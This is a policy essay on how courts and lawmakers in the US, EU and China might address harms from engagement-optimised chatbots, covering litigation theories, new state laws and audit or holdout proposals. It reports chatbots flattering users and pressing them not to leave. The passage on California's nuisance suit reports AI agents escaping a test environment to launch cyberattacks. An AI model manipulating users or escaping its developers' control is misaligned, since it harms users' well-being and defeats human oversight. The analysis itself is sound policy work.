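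A company might answer that its model only rearranges other people's words at a user's request. This defence is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a web page, but poor when the chatbot tells a user that it alone understands them. OpenAI raised Section 230 among its defences in *Raine*. Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. *Garcia* doesn't settle whether Section 230 protects chatbots, because Character Technologies didn't rely on it when asking Judge Conway to dismiss the case.

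The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, could be a better defence. Courts have dismissed suits by parents who blamed a song for a child's suicide, and in 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat the information in a mushroom guide as a product after readers were poisoned. Character Technologies argued that its characters' lines deserved similar protection. Judge Conway left the question open. She was "not prepared" to hold that the lines were speech at that stage of the case, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech.

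A free-speech defence should be weak against claims about age checks, notifications or the lack of a time limit, because these don't depend on what the model says. Claims about sycophancy, which are the most closely connected to engagement-optimised design, are among the most exposed to the defence. A company that trains a model to agree with people has influenced what the model expresses, and a court that orders the company to make it agree less is interfering with the content of its replies.

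No one at an AI company chooses the words in a given reply, or even sees them, so it is hard to say whose opinion a court would suppress by penalising flattery that a reward signal produced by accident. In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, a victim's widow has argued that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

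The two defences also conflict. If a company says the replies are its own speech, it is harder for it to argue under Section 230 that someone else provided them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and that Section 230 therefore didn't protect them.

Some courts have avoided both questions. In 2025 a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law in rejecting a radio host's claim over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented. The court noted that the journalist who got the reply hadn't believed it. The states' main claims also avoid much of the problem, because they concern what OpenAI told the public about its product, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

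### Penalties for misleading the public

Under a typical state consumer-protection law, the state has to show that a company made claims likely to mislead ordinary people, but it usually doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. The court can then impose a penalty for each violation, up to $2,500 in California. If a California court counted 100,000 misleading messages as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $250 million.

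California used this approach against Johnson & Johnson over its advertising of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. In 2022, an appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million, at $1,250 per violation, without requiring the state to identify the patients the advertising had misled. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the jury imposed a penalty of $375 million, separate from the fund the court later ordered.

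But a deception claim depends on what the company said. A chatbot company could avoid liability without changing its product's design if it publishes honest warnings or never calls the product safe. Praise such as "trustworthy" may also be too vague to count as a factual claim. A regulator's earlier approval of the wording can also undermine a case. In 2005 the Illinois Supreme Court threw out a $10.1 billion judgment that smokers had won under the state's consumer-fraud law over cigarettes labelled "light", because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had authorised such terms.

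Many of these laws also prohibit unfair practices, even when no deception is involved. Under the FTC's test, which some states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people", which closely fits a slight effect across a population. However, the same statement says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A state would therefore have a stronger case with evidence of lost sleep, lost money or illness than with loneliness scores.

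### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as the use of a road or a river. The state has to show that the defendant contributed substantially to the problem, but it doesn't have to trace each victim's injury to the defendant. The court can order abatement, which means the defendant has to stop or pay to repair the damage.

Local governments in California used nuisance law to sue lead paint companies, even though they could not show which company had made the paint in any particular house. In 2017, an appeals court largely upheld a ruling that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting paint they knew was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. For chatbots, abating a nuisance could mean paying for crisis services or school counsellors.

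Other courts have refused to stretch nuisance that far. Rhode Island's Supreme Court overturned a lead-paint verdict in 2008 for two main reasons:

1. The harm to each poisoned child violated that child's own rights. Adding up many such harms did not create a right belonging to the public.
2. The companies no longer controlled the paint by the time it hurt anyone.

The first objection is serious for chatbots, because a million people who are each lonelier at home look more like a million private injuries than a public one, such as a blocked road. A state might have more success suing over the costs to schools or hospitals. The second objection hardly applies, since a chatbot company still controls its product while people use it and can change it quickly.

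In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It held that nuisance law did not cover the making and selling of lawful products, and that such policy problems were for the legislature. Ohio's highest court also blocked an opioid nuisance claim in 2024, because of a state product liability statute. Florida will have to persuade its own courts to follow California and New Mexico instead.

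Scripps News's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about cyberattacks by AI agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment, and says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A win for California could make it easier to use nuisance law against AI companies. But it would be little guide to how courts would treat engagement-optimised products, because breaking into other people's computers is a much clearer interference than flattering a company's own customers.

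### Market-share liability

Courts have sometimes made companies pay in proportion to their sales. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and she couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. If she won, a company with 20% of the sales would pay 20% of her damages, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills.

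Dividing damages by market share helps plaintiffs who can't identify which company sold the product that harmed them. DES daughters, for example, could show that the drug had caused their tumours but not which company had sold it. Chatbot users know which company's product they used but need to show that it caused their illness, and dividing the damages doesn't help with that, even when many companies cause the harm together.

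Chatbots also differ from one another much more than pills made to a single formula. Companion apps, for example, vary widely in how often they press departing users to stay, so making each company pay in proportion to its sales would penalise companies with careful designs along with those with manipulative ones. Courts have refused to apply this method to asbestos products partly because some were more dangerous than others, and New York's highest court refused to apply it to handguns in 2001.

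### Class actions

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. This can make a claim worth bringing when each person has lost only a few dollars. To get damages for a class in federal court, the plaintiffs must show, among other things, that the questions common to the whole class outweigh those that affect only individual members.

In *Castano v. American Tobacco* (1996), a federal appeals court broke up a proposed class of all nicotine-dependent Americans, partly because it would be difficult to handle so many different individual claims and state laws in one trial. A class of everyone whom ChatGPT has made emotionally reliant on it would have similar problems. One member might have had depression for years, another might have chosen a flirtatious personality for the chatbot, and a third might have stopped using it after a month.

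Florida's Supreme Court found a partial way around this in 2006. It rejected a $145 billion punitive award to a class of smokers and broke up the class, but kept some of the jury's findings, including that nicotine is addictive and that the companies had concealed the dangers. Thousands of smokers could then use these findings in their own suits. Plaintiffs could similarly ask one jury whether a chatbot's design was defective and leave causation to later trials. That would make suits cheaper, but the person with a 21% chance of having been harmed would still lose.

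Class members in federal court also need a concrete injury to recover damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them recover damages for this, because the agency hadn't sent the others' reports to anyone. By that reasoning, if a chatbot raised its users' risk of illness, those who stayed well would probably get no damages. OpenAI's terms of use have also required many disputes to go to individual arbitration, which can prevent a class action.

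Claims about data are better suited to class actions, because the company has often done the same thing to every class member. On 13 October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Even if they win, the case won't determine how ChatGPT affected anyone's mental health.

### Asking a court to stop the conduct

Plaintiffs can also ask for a court order instead of compensation. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer group, and three other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

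The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, including nuisance law. Private plaintiffs can get court orders and the return of money, but not damages, so they don't have to prove how much harm any person suffered.

The non-profits have to show that they themselves lost money or property because of the practice. California voters added this condition in 2004, after lawyers had used the law to demand settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so this part of the case is plausible.

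It will be harder to persuade a judge to halt the work of five companies over disasters that may never happen. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on warnings by the companies' leaders. Those warnings show that the companies knew of a risk, but not that developing AI is illegal. No court had ruled on the suit by mid-November.

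Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the non-profits call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and releasing models that can escape human control. None of the five is about engagement, but another group could use the same law to seek a much narrower order, such as one ending guilt-inducing replies when users say goodbye. The group would have to show either that the practice violates a statute, which might be one of the new laws on chatbots, or that it is unfair. A judge could grant such an order more easily than a freeze on AI, and the company could comply within days.

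### The case against regulating through litigation

Critics object that such lawsuits bypass elected legislatures. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary who wanted tougher rules on tobacco and guns, made this objection in 2000 to government suits against both industries. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that the tobacco settlement worked like a tax on smokers that no legislature had passed, because the companies raised prices to cover it. OpenAI's subscribers could similarly end up paying for a large settlement.

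A trial is also a poor way to judge a product's overall effect, because the jury hears from a bereaved family but not from the people the chatbot helped. Companies could respond to large verdicts by making their chatbots end any conversation about despair. That might reduce their legal risk but leave some distressed users worse off, and those users would find it very hard to sue over a conversation the chatbot cut short.

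Courts may also make conflicting demands. Nine states are pursuing similar claims against OpenAI in separate courts, each of which could order different changes. Bot Mutiny mentions another suit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A company could therefore be sued both for moving too fast and for agreeing with its rivals to slow down. This is a problem for proposals that competitors jointly limit flattery, because a private agreement to do so might violate competition law, whereas obeying a statute would not.

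The objections are strongest against broad orders, such as a freeze on new models, and weaker against suits over false statements, which courts have long handled. Legislatures also wrote the consumer-protection laws that the states are using, and voters elect most state attorneys general. Suits can also uncover facts that lawmakers need. For example, much of what the public knows about Meta's abandoned study of people who left Facebook comes from a court filing.

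Lawsuits can also lead to legislation, even when they fail. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), Calvert describes Florida's suit as a likely playbook for other plaintiffs and a signal to lawmakers about which chatbot features they might prohibit. If cases of a disorder rise by 26%, from 100 to 126, a legislature can act without knowing which 26 people would otherwise have been well.

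## Which rules reach population-level harm, and what would fill the gaps?

Only two of the main American and European rules on chatbots require a company to assess harm to the public as a whole. Both are European, and it is unclear how far they apply to ordinary conversation. American states have passed detailed chatbot laws, but these mostly protect children and people at risk of suicide. If a company updated its chatbot to be slightly more flattering and this made hundreds of millions of adults slightly lonelier, it would probably break none of these laws. The most useful addition would be to require the largest companies to test for such effects and disclose the results, since the evidence of harm is still too mixed to justify banning much.

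### People in crisis

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. According to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), it covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. That probably includes ChatGPT, however OpenAI markets it.

New York's Article 47, in force since November 2025, is narrower. According to the copy in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), it covers systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship and exempts those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. It may therefore not protect someone who uses a general assistant as a confidant, the problem Shevlin foresaw.

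The New York and California laws both require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. New York also requires companies to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human. Its attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. In California, an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

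From July 2027, companies must also tell California how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, and the state will publish the data. This is the closest either law comes to measuring anything across a population, but the count will be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that more of a company's users are in danger, that the company has gained users, or that it has installed a more sensitive detector. Companies can't include their number of users, because the law limits the report to the count and descriptions of their protocols.

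Earlier drafts of SB 243 included stricter requirements that the enacted law omits. A California Legislature analysis describes a draft that required regular independent audits and a count of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. BillTrack50's *Companion chatbots* (2025) summarises a draft that would have required companies to prevent unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive engagement.

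### Children

Governor Gavin Newsom signed another California law on the subject, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is officially called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second law, Article 48, on 28 October. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of California's new duties start six months later.

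#### California's limits and risk assessments

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets default limits for users under 18 of one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Memory of past conversations and push notifications are off by default, and only a parent can change these settings. (A child could still spend two hours with each of three companies' chatbots.)

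Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering the child more than the context warrants. These rules cover many of the messages that companion apps sent to departing users in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and reduce those it finds. But it has to consider psychological harm only if the harm is severe, foreseeable for a reasonable child, and the result of the child's own use. A slight rise in loneliness among a million children wouldn't count, nor would harm to their friends. An assessment done before launch also can't measure the new version's effects over a year.

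Enforcement is better suited to harms that affect large numbers of children. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, and $15,000 for an intentional one, without proving that any child was injured. If a company negligently sent notifications to 100,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. Children can also sue over certain violations that harmed them, but emotional harm has to amount to serious distress. GovBuddy's text rules out private suits under California's Unfair Competition Law, so a campaign group couldn't use that law to enforce the ban on discouraging breaks.

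SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including break reminders every three hours. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. This appears to leave six months in which neither set of duties applies.

#### New York's banned features

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans 12 features outright. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, ask unprompted questions about their emotions or present anything as its personal opinion. It also may not optimise for engagement in ways that override its safety guardrails. This last rule depends on the company's own guardrails, so it does little to restrict a company that has few.

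The law closes the loophole for general assistants by covering almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation. A productivity tool is exempt only if it can't discuss anything beyond its task.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). For example, if a student asks a chatbot which of two opening sentences is better, "I prefer the second" could be an illegal personal opinion, while "the second is clearer" is probably fine.

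Another rule could put children at risk because it bars the chatbot from using information about a minor's health from an earlier session, with no exception for safety. If a girl says on Monday that she has been starving herself and asks for a strict diet on Tuesday, the chatbot apparently has to ignore her earlier statement. California's limit on memory, by contrast, exempts information needed to keep a child safe.

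The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but users can't sue. An earlier draft let them sue, which the Business Council of New York State said would create "unquantifiable litigation risk" (*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*). The council also argued that Article 47 had been in force for less than six months and should be given time to work. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, also opposed the bill.

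#### Effects on adults

Both states' rules for children could also affect adults. In New York, a company may offer the banned features only to people it has determined to be adults, and a user's word that they are over 18 isn't enough. In California, a company must either determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. Adults who skip the age check could therefore get a less flattering chatbot, although neither legislature set out to protect them.

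The different starting dates may also help researchers. They could compare teenagers in New York with teenagers in Pennsylvania before and after January 2027, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges that got Facebook at different times. This would work only if companies don't make the same changes everywhere at once.

### What has Washington done?

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, and how they test for harm to children before and after release. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry, and demand internal records that outside researchers never see, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. But the inquiry concentrated on children and teenagers, and it doesn't oblige any company to change anything.

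Congress has considered rules for specific products and groups of users rather than for the whole public. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress was doing little to regulate AI while states passed their own laws. By July 2026, 12 states had some form of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse.

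In a December 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposed federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't override state laws by itself, but Congress could. Trump asked that the proposal spare state laws on child safety. If Congress followed that outline, states could still protect children from manipulative chatbots but might lose the power to protect adults.

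### What Europe requires

#### The ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. It materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, or aims to do so.
3. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
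4. It causes significant harm to them, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

National authorities enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Act's preamble, a company need not intend the harm, and harm can build up over time, which helps regulators who object to engagement-optimised design. But flattery that emerges by accident from a reward signal may not be "purposefully" manipulative, and a tiny increase in loneliness is probably not "significant harm". So the ban is more likely to catch a chatbot that persuades lonely people to hand over their savings than one that makes many people slightly lonelier.

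#### Duties for the most powerful models

The AI Act also requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. The definition includes risks to public health and to society as a whole, so it is broad enough to cover aggregate effects. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta did not. Signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code describes as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. That description fits an influence campaign better than a chatbot that users come to rely on emotionally. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a company could add emotional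 reliance to its list, but the company is the first to judge whether it belongs there.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training compute is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × words or word fragments in the training data

Meta trained Llama-3.1-70B, the model Kirk and colleagues made warmer and colder, on about 15 trillion tokens. With 70 billion parameters, that takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Yet the model was capable enough to increase people's attachment to it. Training compute is a poor guide to whether people will grow attached to a model, although it is a sensible guide to whether the model could help with a cyberattack. The Commission can designate models below the threshold on other grounds, including their reach.

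#### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring the right kind of assessment. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to users' well-being. They must repeat the assessment at least once a year and pay for an independent audit. The Act's preamble mentions designs that may stimulate behavioural addictions.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and it must comply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

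But many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the EU's designation as covering only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. On that reading, OpenAI would have to assess the risks of a search for antidepressants but not those of a two-hour conversation about feeling worthless.

Vermeulen and Lemoine are more hopeful, arguing that the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" that companies must also assess. The Commission has said that it can investigate related systems "where applicable", which leaves the question open. The broader reading makes more sense, because the same model writes the replies whether or not it has searched the web. OpenAI will in any case have to include its advertising system in the assessment, so the Commission can at least ask how ads affect the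 company's incentives.

These duties mostly don't apply to companion apps. The Act defines an online platform as a service that lets users spread their own content to the public, while Replika's users mostly talk in private to a character the company supplies. Few such apps are likely to reach the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU anyway.

#### Compensation and consumer law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective chatbot won't have to prove that the company was careless. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage, but loneliness without an illness doesn't. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the defect caused the harm, but only if the claimant first shows that it likely did. The person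 with a 21% chance of having been harmed would probably still lose.

The Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would add nearly 20 obligations to existing rules on unfair commercial practices, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would also address addictive features and ban "dark patterns", designs that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports possible fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and national governments must still agree on the text.

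The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. Across about 450 million people, that is roughly €30 each. Hardly anyone would go to court over that amount, which is a good reason to have a regulator. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal still leaves users to do too much to protect themselves. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances but want clearer wording, and leave open whether the proposal will protect people who use AI agents.

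### China's approach

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that directly address dependence, in adults as well as children. The final terms may differ, but the draft would bar companies from designing services to replace users' social contact or induce dependence. Companies would have to assess how dependent users have become and intervene when they show signs of addiction. Services would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

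The draft requires a security assessment for services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, covering matters such as how long people use them. This would give the regulator some of the population data that American law doesn't require. But a company has to monitor intimate conversations closely to judge each person's dependence. The draft also bans content that the state considers a threat to national security, so the same monitoring could help detect dissent.

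### Who gets protection, and who has to look?

| Rule | Whom it mainly protects | Who enforces it | Must anyone assess effects on the whole public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force | People in crisis; minors | Injured users | No, but companies will count crisis referrals |
| California's SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | Children | Prosecutors; harmed children | No, only severe harm to children |
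| New York's Article 47, in force | People in crisis | Attorney general | No |
| New York's Article 48, from January 2027 | Minors | Attorney general | No |
| AI Act's ban on manipulation, in force | Anyone at risk of significant harm | National authorities | No |
| AI Act's duties for the most capable models, in force | The public | European Commission | Yes, for systemic risks |
| Digital Services Act, for ChatGPT by January 2027 | The public | Mainly the European Commission | Yes, but perhaps only for search |
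| Product Liability Directive, for new products from 9 December 2026 | Injured people | Courts | No |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Users, especially children and older people | Government regulators | Partly, in larger services' security assessments |

Lawmakers' focus on children is defensible, because children can't consent as adults can and voters agree on protecting them more readily than on anything else in this field. But all the large trials of chatbots' effects recruited adults, so lawmakers have regulated most heavily where there is the least experimental evidence, and they have asked for very little new evidence about adults.

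### Which proposals would fill the gaps?

#### A duty of care

A statutory duty of care against foreseeable harm could protect adults as well as children. A regulator could enforce it with evidence about groups of users, without having to identify individual users whom a chatbot had harmed. Unlike a list of 12 banned features, the duty would also cover features that lawmakers hadn't anticipated.

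The duty's vagueness is a serious drawback. Companies can't know in advance what a regulator will consider reasonable, so they could become overcautious, as they might after large verdicts. In the United States, they would also argue that the government was using the duty to control what chatbots say. It is also hard to call a rise in loneliness foreseeable while trials have produced conflicting results on whether ordinary chatbots cause one.

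A narrower duty would avoid much of this. The law could require the largest companies to test for specified effects, keep the results and respond to them, without regulating what their chatbots say. The value of this duty would depend on the quality of the tests.

#### Long-run experiments

The best test would be a compulsory long-run holdout, with a random group kept on the older version. To detect a shift of 0.02 standard deviations, a company needs 39,000 survey responses per group. If one user in ten answers, it has to invite 780,000 people across the two groups, or about 0.1% of 800 million users.

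A company could comply by running a study too small to detect harm. To prevent this, the regulator could require the company to rule out a harm larger than 0.02 standard deviations, instead of asking only whether the study found proof of harm. A small study would then fail because its margin of error would be too wide. If the true effect is zero, a study with 39,000 people per group would have about an 80% chance of passing. The regulator should also fix the main outcomes beforehand, because with 20 independent outcomes, each tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

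Companies already experiment on their users to raise retention, so a legal requirement would mainly make them measure something besides retention as well. Many people dislike being experimented on, however. In 2014, Facebook faced an outcry over a study that had altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether their moods changed. Companies could ask for consent before the survey and end the experiment early if one group fared clearly worse.

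The burden on small firms is harder to avoid. An app with 200,000 users can't find 78,000 willing participants. It could run a joint study with similar apps, or the requirement could apply only above a certain size.

#### Data for outside researchers

The Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a right to request data on systemic risks from designated services, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect this right to apply to ChatGPT. The Act also gives other researchers access to publicly available data, but that will be of little help in studying chatbots because their conversations are private.

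The main objection to giving researchers access to conversations is privacy. Removing names doesn't resolve it, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in what they write. But researchers can answer many questions without the conversations. To find out whether a new version affected loneliness, they need to know which version each volunteer had, how often that person used it and how they answered a survey. A law could give researchers access to this information and let them see transcripts only from people who choose to donate them.

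Companies may also fear that researchers will reveal trade secrets or publish misleading correlations. Secure computers and confidentiality rules can protect the secrets. Misleading correlations would be less likely if researchers could use data from the companies' own randomised tests, with the groups intact, rather than usage logs alone.

#### Independent audits

California will require companies to have their chatbots' child safety audited by 2029, and every two years after that. The auditor must be independent, and its payment can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary, but the full report stays confidential even if the attorney general obtains it.

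An audit can show that a company followed its procedures without showing that users are better off. Critics see the same weakness in the Meta settlement's auditor. California partly addresses this by requiring auditors to describe how the company tested whether its safeguards worked, but they don't have to run their own trials.

Until 2032, the audit requirement exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small firms a cost they may not be able to afford, but it probably also exempts most makers of companion apps. The total time people spend on a product might be a fairer measure than revenue. Suppose an assistant has 50 million users who each spend five minutes a day on it, and a companion app has three million who each spend 90 minutes. People would spend 250 million minutes a day on the assistant and 270 million on the companion app, though the assistant's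 maker may earn far more.

#### Well-being figures beside engagement figures

Companies could also publish survey results on users' sleep, loneliness and time with friends whenever they report daily active users. Investors who now see only growth figures could then ask about these results too, and managers would find it harder to present a rise in retention as a success if it came with worse sleep.

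But a higher average doesn't always mean that users are better off. Suppose 90 users rate their well-being at 7 out of 10, and ten rate theirs at 2, for an average of 6.5. If the unhappy ten leave, the average rises to 7, although nobody feels better. A company could also train its chatbot to cheer people up just before the survey. Results from a holdout would be more reliable, provided the company kept surveying people who left.

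Free speech protections may also be an obstacle. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online services report on how their designs might expose children to harmful content, because it forced companies to give opinions on contested matters. SB 1119's risk assessments could face a similar challenge. A requirement to publish figures, such as the share of users who saw a friend that week, should be easier to defend because companies would only have to report facts.

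#### Limits on training with retention data

Lawmakers could forbid companies to train chatbots directly on whether people come back or how long they talk. That would have stopped Chai from training its picker on which replies kept conversations going. SB 1119 may already partly do this for children, because it lets companies use personal information from a child's chats only for certain purposes, such as providing the service the child asked for, keeping users safe and obeying the law. A company could argue that training for retention helps to maintain the service, but a court might disagree.

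A ban on training with adults' retention data would be easy to get around. A company could train several versions without that data, release the one with the highest return rate and end up with much the same product. The ban also wouldn't cover thumbs-up ratings or the example answers used in fine-tuning, both of which can teach a model to flatter. Retention data is partly a measure of quality, because people stop using a chatbot that gives bad answers, so a ban would deprive companies of some useful information without removing the main sources of flattery. Requiring companies to test how each version affects users before releasing it to everyone would cover flattery from any source.
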